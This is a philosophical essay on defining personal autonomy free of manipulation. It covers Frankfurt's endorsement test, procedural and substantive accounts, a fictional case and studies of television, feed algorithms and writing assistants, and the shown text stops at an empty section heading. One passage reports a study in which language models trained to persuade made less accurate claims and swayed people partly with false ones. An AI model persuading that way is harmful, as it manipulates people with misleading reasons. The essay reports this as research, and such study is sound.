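# Can autonomy free of manipulation be defined when technology shapes human values?

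## What a definition of manipulation-free autonomy has to do

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. The idea is central to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and John Stuart Mill's liberalism. Outside philosophy, doctors ask for informed consent out of respect for autonomy. The usual objection to paternalism, which means interfering with someone against her will for her own good, is that it violates her autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, last revised in 2025), an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that she takes as her own and that are not "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces".

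A definition of manipulation-free autonomy has to distinguish influences that leave a value a person's own from those that do not. Everyone's values have outside causes, including family, school, church and technology. If all of these causes counted as distorting, nobody would be autonomous, and if none did, "free of manipulation" would exclude nothing. A harder question is whether anyone can make this distinction without borrowing the standards of a particular culture or taking a particular technology for granted.

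### Competence and authenticity

Philosophers commonly divide the definition of autonomy into a competence condition and an authenticity condition. The competence condition covers abilities such as reasoning, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. The authenticity condition requires that a person's values be her own, in a sense the theory has to specify. On one popular version, a value is her own if she endorses it after reflecting on it. A person can meet one condition without meeting the other. A gambler may sincerely value thrift but lack the self-control to live by it. A cult member may plan, reason and keep her resolutions as well as anyone, but in the service of values that the cult's leader drilled into her.

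Most of the dispute over how manipulation affects autonomy is about authenticity. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of their book on algorithmic decision systems, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) treat the basic capacity for self-government as a minimal requirement that adults can generally meet. Some manipulators leave their victims unable to meet it, but many don't need to.

On most accounts, autonomy in this sense also differs from freedom, because it concerns whether a person's desires are her own rather than whether she can act on them. A hostage who longs to go home can't act on that desire, but it is still her own.

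Local autonomy concerns a single choice, habit or value, while global autonomy concerns a whole life. A smoker who cannot quit may still run the rest of her life perfectly well. Rubel and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. Ali has global autonomy because she does more or less as she pleases, but she lacks local autonomy at work, where her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for a change. Bari lacks global autonomy because she lives in an isolated community that expects her to care for her relatives, cook for the family and obey her husband, but she has local autonomy because she has a great deal of latitude in how she does all this. A change of values is hard to classify as local or global, because even a single value, if it is important enough, will govern thousands of choices.

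The other distinction is between basic and ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of an adult who can speak and answer for herself. Ideal autonomy is the goal of being as authentic and as free of manipulative influence as a person could be, and perhaps nobody has ever reached it. A critic who confuses the two may correctly show that advertising has left someone short of the ideal, and then conclude that other people may overrule her. That conclusion would follow only if she lacked basic autonomy.

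### Procedural or substantive, causal or constitutive

Accounts of autonomy can be procedural or substantive. A procedural account defines autonomy by how a person formed or reviewed a value, whatever its content, while a substantive account builds some value into the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* includes a case from the philosopher Uma Narayan that shows the difference. The women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and mobility, but they also prize the modesty and standing it gives them. On a procedural account, their preference is autonomous if they have reflected on it in the right way. A weakly substantive account also requires some attitude to oneself, such as self-respect. A strongly substantive account rules out certain preferences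 by their content, so that nobody could autonomously prefer to be subservient.

The second line concerns the role of other people and institutions. On a causally relational account, they help or hinder autonomy without being part of what it is, while on a constitutively relational account they are part of its definition. A slave whose powers of reflection have survived intact is still autonomous on the causal account, however great a wrong slavery does him. On the constitutive account, he lacks autonomy simply because someone else has power over his life, whatever his state of mind.

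Procedural accounts are often causal and substantive accounts are often constitutive, but they need not be. Andrea Westlund makes autonomy depend on a readiness to answer other people's challenges to one's commitments. Her definition therefore refers to other people but leaves the content of the commitments open. A theorist who requires self-respect for autonomy includes a value in the definition, but may regard friends and parents only as causes of that self-respect.

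### Three ways to be independent of culture and technology

Someone who calls a definition of autonomy independent of culture and technology might mean that its conditions mention no facts outside the person, that they presuppose no contested values, or that they separate manipulation from acceptable influence without relying on any society's norms.

Independence of outside facts is the easiest of these to check, since it only requires reading the conditions. In *The Autonomous Life* (2014), the philosopher Garnett sorted theories in roughly this way. Pure nonsocial views make no essential reference to other agents, pure social views use only social conditions, and hybrid views use both. He added that a nonsocial theory can still include a social account of how people become autonomous. The causes of autonomy are always social. As Joel Feinberg observed, in a passage that Rubel and colleagues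 quote, nobody selects her own language and traditions or invents her technology afresh. A definition of autonomy can still be nonsocial, just as a definition of a prime number need not mention the teachers from whom people learn arithmetic. Theories that refer to the history of a person's values are a borderline case, because that history takes place partly inside the person and partly outside.

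The definition should also be independent of contested values. Suppose a woman rationally, and without anyone manipulating her, decides to enter a convent where she will live under the command of others. A theorist may hold that she is not autonomous there, whatever led her to enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection, which is that "autonomous" then applies only to ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. Defenders of such substantive accounts reply that a purely neutral procedure may fail to capture why people care about autonomy at all, and that a thin value does no harm if reasonable people with very different outlooks could all accept it. This reply has some force, and it shows why the test should exclude only contested values. But it supports only values that thin, and people who invoke self-respect often mean something thicker, such as regarding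 oneself as an equal in marriage.

Theorists of autonomy most easily overlook the remaining claim, independence of social norms, because they tend to include "free from manipulation" in their conditions and leave others to define "manipulation", who have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys a literature in which philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion but disagree about nearly everything else. Not every influence that falls between coercion and rational persuasion can count as manipulation. For example, a man who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression, and how he dresses that day is very poor evidence of what he is usually like, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating anyone.

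Everybody expects the suit, but that seems a weak reason for calling it acceptable. Expectations vary between places and periods, and technology changes them. If they carried much weight, a company could make an intrusive method of persuasion less manipulative just by using it until everyone was used to it, which is hard to accept. Shlomo Cohen, who thinks that manipulation has no strict definition, includes how far an influence departs from what people would expect in the situation, but only as one of several typical features. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" also leaves room for social norms, because whoever applies the definition has to supply a view of what is wrong. Allen Wood argues for definitions that identify manipulation by objective facts about the influence and leave the moral argument for afterwards. A definition of that kind would be a good candidate for one that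 doesn't depend on social norms.

An account can pass one of these tests and fail another. The requirement that a person regard herself as the moral equal of everyone else refers only to her own attitude, not to outside facts, but it presupposes a value that is contested in many communities. Garnett's own proposal is nearly the opposite, because it refers to other people but prescribes no values. For him, a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to subject her to their wills. He even allows that some forms of arrogance make a person more autonomous, because arrogant people are hard to push around. He also doesn't need a society's norms to say when a change to someone's preferences goes too far. It goes too far if she would not endorse the influencer's intention on learning of it, and an endorsement produced by earlier subjection does not count. A hypnotist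 whom a smoker hires to help him quit does not subject him to her will, but she would if she also secretly gave him a desire to buy her book. Garnett's account may still depend on norms when he discusses threats, since he has to ask when resistance would be reasonable, though he leans towards judging that by the psychology of the person under threat.

### The requirements on a good definition

A definition should count most adults as having basic autonomy, because autonomy is connected with legal and moral responsibility, equal political standing and protection from paternalism, and nearly all adults have a claim to these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats fit with such judgements as a guide and "hardly a hard and fast test", which seems right. A definition that disqualified half the population would need a very strong argument, but we can't rule one out in advance.

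This requirement alone is easy to satisfy. Narayan proposes that a choice is autonomous as long as the person is a normal adult, without serious cognitive or emotional impairments, and nobody has literally coerced her. Most people meet these conditions, but so do most victims of confidence tricksters, so a definition must also exclude clear cases of manipulation. Philosophers often use the example of a hypnotist who implants a desire together with wholehearted approval of it. A definition that requires only that a person's desires fit her attitudes to them would count the hypnotist's victim as autonomous. Hypnosis almost certainly has nothing like this power, so the example tests a definition's logic but tells us little about actual dangers. A more ordinary case appears in the 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which a husband arranges small deceptions until his wife believes she is losing her mind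 and stops trusting her own judgement.

Ordinary upbringing, on the other hand, should not count as manipulation, but it is difficult to exclude. Parents deliberately implant values in children who cannot consent, and hope that the children will come to approve of those values. Described that way, parents closely resemble the hypnotist. Garnett partly agrees. He thinks that the people who raised and taught us subject each of us to their wills to some extent, and that a person who could create herself from nothing would be more autonomous than we are, though he thinks it a delusion that anyone could. To separate education from indoctrination, he imagines two schools that both instil beliefs they take to be true and values they take to be good. Enlightened College also trains its pupils to question what it teaches, while Indoctrination High prevents them from learning how. Graduates of the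 College will probably revise some of what they learned, so their teachers' intentions have less influence on how they act as adults. This is true even of the values a graduate has so far kept, because she might have dropped them.

This is a plausible way to tell good schooling from bad, but it is less clear that it works for adults. An advertiser may change what a woman wants over a few months without changing her ability to question things, and we may still suspect that he manipulated her. The ability to revise a value gives some protection against manipulation, but a person who has it may still have been manipulated.

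Finally, a definition should separate self-rule from what philosophers call right-rule, or choosing correctly, because people can govern themselves badly. If every foolish or harmful value counted as inauthentic, an observer could dismiss any choice she disapproved of as not really the chooser's own, and autonomy would no longer protect anyone from interference. But some cases make the two hard to separate. In 1991 Paul Benson described an eighteen-year-old student who excels at her work, has many friends and leads an active life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, her cosmetics and the shape of her body. To many readers, her concern with her looks does not seem to be her own. They have to explain that reaction without relying on the fact that the concern is bad for her, or accept that their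 definition includes some standard of right choice.

### Mara

A single fictional case makes the accounts easier to compare. Mara is 24. Eighteen months ago she cared little about her looks, but now a lean, disciplined body is central to who she is. She endorses this value, and when she thinks about how she came by it, she does not mind. Her reasoning and self-control are as good as most people's, so her competence is not in question.

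Her story has three versions, which differ only in what happened during the eighteen months:

- In version A, a friend and a running club drew her in.
- In version B, a video feed did. Its software ranked clips by how long they were likely to keep her watching, fitness clips kept her watching, and nobody intended that she should come to value anything in particular.
- In version C, a company that sells supplements targeted her with its advertising when her data showed that she was feeling insecure.

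Most people will probably find version A harmless and version C manipulative, and will hesitate over version B. Each of these reactions can be disputed. Many philosophers list peer pressure as a manipulative tactic, and a running club can exert a lot of it. Whether version B can involve manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intention or only carelessness. Mara also doesn't show the distress that makes Benson's student look like a victim, so a critic cannot cite unhappiness as a sign that something went wrong.

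Mara's present state of mind is the same in all three versions, so an account based only on that state must lead to the same verdict on each. Anyone who claims that the value is her own in version A but not in version C needs a further fact about either how the value arose or what the seller did.

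## How technology and culture shape what people value

A video feed can get Mara to exercise more without changing her values, and much of the evidence on technology and culture does not support the stronger claim that values have changed. Her behaviour changes if she takes up running, and her beliefs change if she comes to think that running will add years to her life. If she now ranks a run above an evening with friends, her preferences have changed too. A value, in the sense that matters for autonomy, is a standard by which she judges her preferences and herself. Her values change if she comes to think that a disciplined body is part of a good life.

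People often change what they do without changing what they value. A gym that halves its prices gets more visitors, although they want the same things as before. A man who learns that butter is bad for his heart may give it up because he values his health as much as he always did.

In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems affect what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use "preference" broadly but sort preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. These layers seem to change at different speeds. Hunger can change what someone wants within an hour. But the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Kanwal and Tran cite, argues that people's core values depend on the conditions of their early lives, and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. If he is right, an experiment lasting a few weeks will mostly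 detect changes in wants and opinions.

Answers to a questionnaire can depend on how the questions are worded. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. People may therefore form their answers on the spot, so a single answer is weak evidence of a settled value.

### Five routes from a technology to a value

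Technology most obviously changes what people value by giving them new options. The economists Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner estimate that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from about 85 percent to under 5 percent. In many countries, sex before marriage went from shameful to ordinary. It is less clear how much anyone's values changed. Someone who condemned sex before marriage because it produced children nobody could support could now accept it without changing her values, while someone who thought it impure had to give up some of her values to accept it. The economist Marina Adshade adds that some of the people who followed the new norm conceived anyway, and as their numbers grew, having a child outside marriage also lost some of its stigma.

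A new option can also create a new obligation. When telephones were attached to walls, people rarely had to explain being out of reach, but someone who doesn't answer a mobile phone may have to explain why.

Technology also directs attention. Kanwal and Tran draw on work ranging from Martin Heidegger to the psychology of perception, which holds that a tool makes some features of a situation stand out and others recede. They infer that lasting changes in what people attend to "plausibly alter" what they come to seek. The hedge is appropriate because the studies they cite on television, the internet and smartphones concern attentional habits, task-switching and sensitivity to rewards, rather than values. Redirecting people's attention does not always distort their view. Iris Murdoch described a mother who thinks her son's wife vulgar, makes herself look again, and comes to see the young woman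 as refreshingly simple. If Mara's feed fills her evenings with images of lean bodies, it may distort her view of what matters, but it may also show her something worth caring about that she had overlooked.

Technology can also shape values through social norms, though more slowly, because norms depend on what other people do and expect. By some accounts, washing machines saved women less work than one might think, because families came to expect cleaner clothes. Once office workers can answer email in the evening, colleagues soon expect them to. People may conform to such norms without accepting them. In a field experiment in Rwanda, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation, while others listened to one about health. Those who heard the reconciliation programme changed their view of what their neighbours considered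 proper, and they changed some of their behaviour. Their personal beliefs hardly changed, so their behaviour alone would have been a misleading measure of what they believed.

Feedback on people's behaviour can change their preferences. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, people who have made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preferences were weak. A recommender system then offers more of whatever a person chose, which gives her more occasions to choose it again. Scores and counts can also change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for when a person starts with a rich value, such as health, meets a simplified measure of it, such as a daily step count, and lets the measure replace it. Mara might have begun by wanting to feel well and ended by wanting a number.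 This looks more like a change of value than most of the examples so far, because she now judges her day by the number. Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and how often value capture happens is an empirical question.

The last way technology shapes values is by changing the concepts people use to make moral judgments. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, and doctors then had to decide whether they could take organs from it. The new concept of brain death gave them an answer. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) uses this case and that of "reproductive autonomy" to argue that concepts shape the moral effects of a technology. A doctor who accepted the new concept could still believe that nobody may take vital organs from the living, but she would apply that value very differently. A critic might reply that a society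 that changes who counts as dead has changed more than how it applies a value.

### Philosophical accounts of moral change, and the case of Google Glass

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* is a reply to the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who had catalogued the mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. They sorted these into changes in how people decide, relate to one another, and perceive situations. The reply places conceptual mediation at a second level, where it gives the other mechanisms their moral significance. Both works are about what people believe is good or right and how they act on those beliefs, so someone could accept both and still hold that moral truth never changes.

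Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in his theory of mediation that a technology helps to form the relation between people and their world, and so plays a part in their moral decisions. His best-known example is obstetric ultrasound. A scan shows the foetus as a separate being and measures features such as the fold at the back of its neck, so the foetus becomes a possible patient and its parents have a decision to make. They may never have wanted that decision, but once the scan is available, declining it is also a choice.

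Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, concludes from this and similar work that philosophers should blur the boundary between human beings and artefacts. Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn object that he goes too far. They argue that an artefact can change people's options and knowledge, which matters morally, but that agency remains entirely with the people. The ultrasound case seems to support their reading as well as his, since it can be described entirely in terms of new information and new options.

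If no boundary separates Mara from the devices through which she sees the world, autonomy cannot be defined by whether her values came from inside or outside her. Verbeek still thinks freedom is possible. Drawing on Michel Foucault's late writings, he treats it as something people achieve by working out how to live with the technologies that influence them. This idea is attractive, but it leaves open what makes one way of living with a technology free and another merely compliant.

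Tsjalling Swierstra's work on technomoral change focuses on disruption. On his account, much of morality consists of routines that people follow without noticing. When a new technology creates a situation that a routine doesn't fit, people have to say what the routine was for, and they may find that they disagree.

Google Glass is a convenient case because the disruption was so quick. In 2013 Google released spectacles with a small display, a camera and a connection to its online services. The company had considered privacy, which it understood as the wearer's control over her own data, but the people around her had a different concern. They could not reliably tell whether she was filming, and they became suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym changing rooms. Olya Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of the device and found people working out what bothered them. Some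 of the answers had little to do with control over data, such as the freedom to be in public without anyone paying close attention, or the worry that a machine would preserve moments that people would otherwise forget.

Pragmatist philosophers of technology have analysed such cases using John Dewey's theory of value. Dewey distinguished an immediate liking or disliking, a considered judgement about a particular situation, and a general value that people carry from one situation to the next. In the case of Glass, the bystander first felt uneasy without knowing what was wrong, and her existing idea of privacy as control over information was of limited help. Through inquiry she arrived at an understanding of privacy that fit the situation. If she applies that understanding only to Glass, she has only reinterpreted her value, but the general value has changed if she and many others go on to apply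 it to doorbells, drones and phones.

The right to be forgotten in European law may be an example of the larger change. The early internet encouraged an ideal of keeping everything for good. Then people lost jobs over old photographs, or couldn't find work because a search for their names brought up an old conviction. In 2014 the European Court of Justice established what became known as the right to be forgotten in the Costeja González case. But Britain had allowed certain offenders to leave their convictions behind since 1974, so the ruling could equally be described as applying an old value to a new technology. Sustainability is a better candidate for a new value. The term goes back to German forestry in 1713, but large numbers of people began to judge economies by it only in the later twentieth century.

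The Glass case has the same ambiguity. A woman who has always hated strangers staring through her window needs no new value to object when a stranger films her in a changing room. She may have discovered something about a value she already had. Discovery and change can look alike to observers, and probably to the person herself, which is a problem for any account that relies on a person's own report of how her values developed.

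These accounts allow technology to change values in more than one direction. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* rejects determinism and allows that a technology may leave a society polarised between incompatible sets of values. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* examines four historical episodes of radical moral change and finds several mechanisms behind them. Such accounts also don't settle which changes are acceptable. *Understanding value change* treats normative accounts of value change as relatively independent of descriptive ones. This seems correct, since one can know exactly how Google Glass changed people's idea of privacy without knowing whether anybody's autonomy suffered.

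### Television, ploughs and the measurement of values

The best-known study of television and attitudes is *The Power of TV* (2009), by the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster. It used a survey of 180 rural villages in India from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during those years, so the economists could compare changes there with changes in villages whose access stayed the same. Where cable arrived, women found wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also had fewer children and reported more say in household decisions. Some of the effects were about as large as the difference Jensen and Oster associated with five more years of schooling.

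These results call for some caution. In *All you need is cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019) used the same data and code to reproduce most of the findings. But they found no effect on women without education, which is a serious restriction in rural India. When they built the indices on a firmer theoretical basis, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank and the effect on women's autonomy weakened. They also doubted the study's statistical power and found errors in its measurement of school enrolment.

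The survey measured a mix of things. Views on wife-beating come fairly close to a value, because they concern what a husband may do to his wife. A wish for a son is a preference, and it may rest only on a belief about who will support the parents in old age. The measure of "autonomy" covered matters such as whether a woman needs permission to go to the market. That is independence within the household, which a woman can have or lack whether or not her values are her own. Women may also have learned from television what educated people like to hear, and answered accordingly. The fall in fertility suggests that more than their answers changed, though it doesn't show that every answer was sincere.

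The evidence from Brazil is on a larger scale, but it concerns behavior rather than values. The television network Rede Globo had a near-monopoly on the country's serials and reached different areas in different years. Families in the serials were very small. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 serials, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) compared 3,475 areas using census data from 1970 to 1991. After Globo arrived, a woman's probability of giving birth in a given year was lower by about 6 percent of the average, roughly the difference associated with two more years of education. The reduction was 8 percent for women aged 25 to 34 and 11 percent for those aged 35 to 44, while women under 25 showed no significant effect. It seems that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting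 later.

La Ferrara and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Fertility did not fall in an area before Globo arrived, and a rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect. Parents within reach of the signal were also more likely to name children after characters in that year's serials. The content of the programmes therefore probably mattered, as well as access to television.

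But the census figures don't measure attitudes, and several changes could explain them. Viewers may have come to think that a small family is better, or they may only have learned that small families were possible and respectable. Some may have always wanted to stop at two and found it easier to tell their husbands. Only the first is plainly a change in values. Several of the serials' writers had political trouble with the military government and deliberately used their scripts to influence values, spreading new ideas about freedom, religion and the position of women. It is hard to say whether this amounts to manipulation, particularly for those of us who approve of the values.

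Nobody adopted the plough in order to change what people value. The economist Ester Boserup proposed that it pushed women out of farm work because it demands upper-body strength, whereas women could do much of the work in societies that farmed with hoes. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested the idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) by combining records of how more than a thousand ethnic groups traditionally farmed with present-day data on work and attitudes. Descendants of plough-using societies are less likely to think that women should have an equal claim to scarce jobs, and fewer of their women work outside the home. Because unequal societies might have been quicker to adopt the plough, they also compared places whose soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, with places that suited crops like millet, and found the same pattern. It also appeared among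 the children of immigrants, who had grown up under different laws and in a different economy.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring values, since it includes a question about who deserves a job. It finds an average tendency over many centuries, so it can't show that a particular man's views about women come from his ancestors' use of the plough. But it suggests that a purely individual solution would be difficult, because even someone who carefully examines his upbringing is unlikely to discover how his ancestors farmed.

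### Feeds, writing tools and persuasive chatbots

Experiments on algorithmic systems can assign people at random, which the television studies couldn't, but they are short and usually measure opinions rather than values. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which almost 5,000 active American users of the social network X spent seven weeks with either an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including which policies should have priority and how to regard the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but their party allegiance did not change. Users who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable movement back, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they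 kept following afterwards.

That asymmetry matters more for autonomy than the size of the effect. A user who turns off the algorithm may think she has removed its influence, but some of it remains in what look like her own choices. Still, the outcomes were opinions on current politics, and someone can change her mind about a court case without changing the standards by which she judges it.

During the 2024 American election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a hundred-point scale, becoming warmer when these posts were moved down and colder when they were moved up. A shift this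 small may matter politically across millions of people, but it falls well short of giving any single user a new value.

Writing assistants can influence how people express themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about cultural subjects such as food and festivals, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. The experiment measured their writing and did not show that they valued their own customs less. People who describe their festivals in someone else's terms for years may eventually see them differently. This is plausible because the concepts people use can shape what they value, but a single session can't establish it.

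There is much more evidence on direct persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations shifted people's agreement with policy statements. Training and instructing the models to persuade made them more persuasive, but also tended to make their claims less accurate. This study, too, measured opinions rather than values. But the loss of accuracy bears on manipulation, because it suggests that a model may change someone's mind by presenting many apparent facts, some of them false, which the person takes to be reasons.

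### Whether autonomy matters in every culture

If technology and culture influence what people value, they may also influence how much people value autonomy. Some critics regard autonomy as a Western ideal, but according to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people everywhere need it. In this theory, a person acts autonomously when she acts willingly and endorses what she does, even if she relies on others or defers to them. For example, a daughter acts autonomously if she looks after her parents because she believes in it, but not if she does it out of guilt or fear.

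In *Differentiating Autonomy from Individualism and Independence* (2003), Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues asked 559 people from South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they would follow various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. Their reasons ranged from outside pressure to guilt to full personal endorsement. In all four countries, people who endorsed the practices more fully reported greater well-being, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist. A later meta-analysis of studies from the United States and East Asia by Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) found a moderate correlation between autonomy and well-being in both, with no reliable difference between them.

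In *Culture and the Self* (1991), Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that many Western people understand themselves as independent, with inner attributes that explain what they do, whereas many people in East Asia understand themselves through their relations with others. They later extended this idea to action. For someone with this interdependent view of herself, a good action may be one that responds well to other people's expectations, and asking whether it came from her own preferences may miss what she cares about.

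An experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) is often cited as evidence that culture shapes what people value. Children aged seven to nine in California worked on word puzzles that either they or someone else had chosen. Anglo-American children did best when they had chosen for themselves, while Asian-American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen.

Defenders of self-determination theory can accept this evidence that choosing for oneself matters less to some children, because the theory never equated autonomy with choosing for oneself. A child who gladly adopts her mother's choice can still be acting autonomously. Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam (2008) found that having a choice mattered less to Chinese children in Hong Kong when they felt close to the adult choosing for them, but feeling that they were acting willingly mattered however close they felt.

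The two sides disagree less about independence than they appear to, and there is fairly good evidence that willing action goes with well-being in many places. But most of this evidence is correlational, so happier people may simply be more inclined to endorse what they do. The questionnaires also measure a person's present attitude to her reasons, so a devoted cult member or the hypnotist's victim would score as highly autonomous. The research supports the view that endorsement matters across cultures, but it can't show that endorsement is enough to make a value one's own, because it measures autonomy by endorsement.

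### The argument from universal influence

A sceptic might use this to argue that nobody is autonomous. The argument is that technology and culture have influenced every adult's values, and a value is a person's own only if no such influence produced it, so no adult has values of her own.

The first premise is almost certainly true. Feinberg's point about inherited language and technology supports it even without the disputed studies. The second premise should be rejected. All beliefs have causes too, and we don't conclude from this that nobody knows anything. A woman who believes a stove is hot because she touched it is in a better position than one who believes it because a hypnotist told her to, although both beliefs have outside causes.

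Touching the stove is a good way to form a belief because it tends to produce true ones. Philosophers have no equally uncontroversial target for values, and if they supplied one, they would risk equating autonomy with having the right values. The comparison with belief therefore shows that a value can have outside causes and still be a person's own, but it doesn't show which causes allow this.

Universal influence doesn't justify the opposite conclusion either. Some people argue that a company's feed is no worse than a village or a church, since something was bound to influence Mara anyway, but everyone absorbs chemicals from the environment, and some of them are still poisonous. The cases above differ in ways that could matter. Nobody designed the plough to change anyone's view of women, while the Brazilian writers hoped to change their viewers' outlook. The chatbots became less accurate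 as they became more persuasive, and X users could not undo the algorithm's effect by turning it off.

None of these differences matches a difference between the five routes. Mara's friend, her feed and the supplement company could all have directed her attention to the same bodies and praised her for the same runs, so we cannot tell from the route whether the value is hers. We also cannot tell by asking what she would have valued without any influence, because without a language, an upbringing or other people she would hardly have had values at all.

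## Individualist accounts: endorsement and personal history

Individualist accounts define autonomy by facts about a person's own mind and its history. Harry Frankfurt thought that whether a value is a person's own depends on her current attitude to it, not on its origin. Most individualist accounts either develop this idea or correct it by also considering how the person came to hold the value.

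### Frankfurt's endorsement test

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argues that persons differ from other creatures that have desires because they also have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have some other desire, or to be rid of it. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, although he has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" only when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

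Frankfurt illustrates the idea with two drug addicts who always give in to their craving. One of them hates his addiction and fights it in every way he can think of. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, and in Frankfurt's terms he identifies with that desire. When he takes the drug, he can sensibly say that a force other than his own made him do it, even though the craving was in his own mind. The other addict may also have some desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. He may be clever about getting the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and puts animals and very young children in the same class.

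Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers of autonomy soon adopted the idea as a test of authenticity. By this test, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, with no remaining conflict or reservation. In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt extended the idea to what people care about. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and would regard losing that desire as a lapse. This seems to describe Mara. If she woke up indifferent to her fitness, she would be alarmed and try to get the old desire back.

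Frankfurt also considered Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. He replied that we become responsible for our characters by identifying with some of our attitudes and rejecting others, whether or not we caused them. In his view, responsibility depends on how we manage ourselves now, not on "the story of how we came to be" in our situation. If he is right, a man could inherit values shaped by his ancestors' use of the plough and still be autonomous.

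This test refers to no facts outside the person and prescribes no values. It also explains why an unwilling addict lacks control over his own will even when nobody else is controlling him. But it does not easily explain why a person's attitudes to her desires should count as more truly hers than the desires themselves.

### The regress of endorsements

A second-order volition is itself a desire, and it may come from the same doubtful source as the desire it approves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that oppression can affect a person's judgments about herself as easily as her everyday decisions. Suppose a woman enjoys painting but wishes she didn't, because her family taught her that art is for idle people. On Frankfurt's test she identifies with the wish and not with the enjoyment, though many of us would suspect that the enjoyment is more truly hers.

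If her wish to want to paint needs endorsement through a third-order desire, that desire will need endorsement too, and the series never ends. Nobody has infinitely many desires about desires. But if the wish needs no endorsement, it is unclear why the desire to paint needed any.

Frankfurt had seen this problem in 1971. He replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has also decided that there is no further question about whether he wants to want this. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that such a commitment is just an arbitrary refusal to continue the series of higher-order desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts the objection and notes that Frankfurt later called his notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure".

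Frankfurt later explained identification as a decision and compared it to checking a sum, an example discussed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone adds up a column of figures, checks the result a few times and decides that no further checking is warranted. She could always check again, but it isn't arbitrary to stop.

The comparison explains how a person can reasonably stop reflecting. But a sum has a correct answer that doesn't depend on when she stops, and someone with a bad method can stop confidently at the wrong total. Frankfurt can't say that a person has stopped at the wrong value in this sense, because he denies that anything is important to her independently of what she cares about. Wholeheartedness therefore ends the regress without showing that the value she stopped at is her own.

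It is also unclear what "identifying" with a desire means. If it only means acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, many traits for which people are plainly responsible, such as impatience, do not count as their own. In his 2005 lectures, Frankfurt leans towards a weak reading, allowing that people may consent to their attitudes "in weary resignation". This makes his account more realistic, because few people are enthusiastic about their whole character, but it also makes the test much easier to pass for someone worn down by years of pressure.

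### The hypnotist and procedural independence

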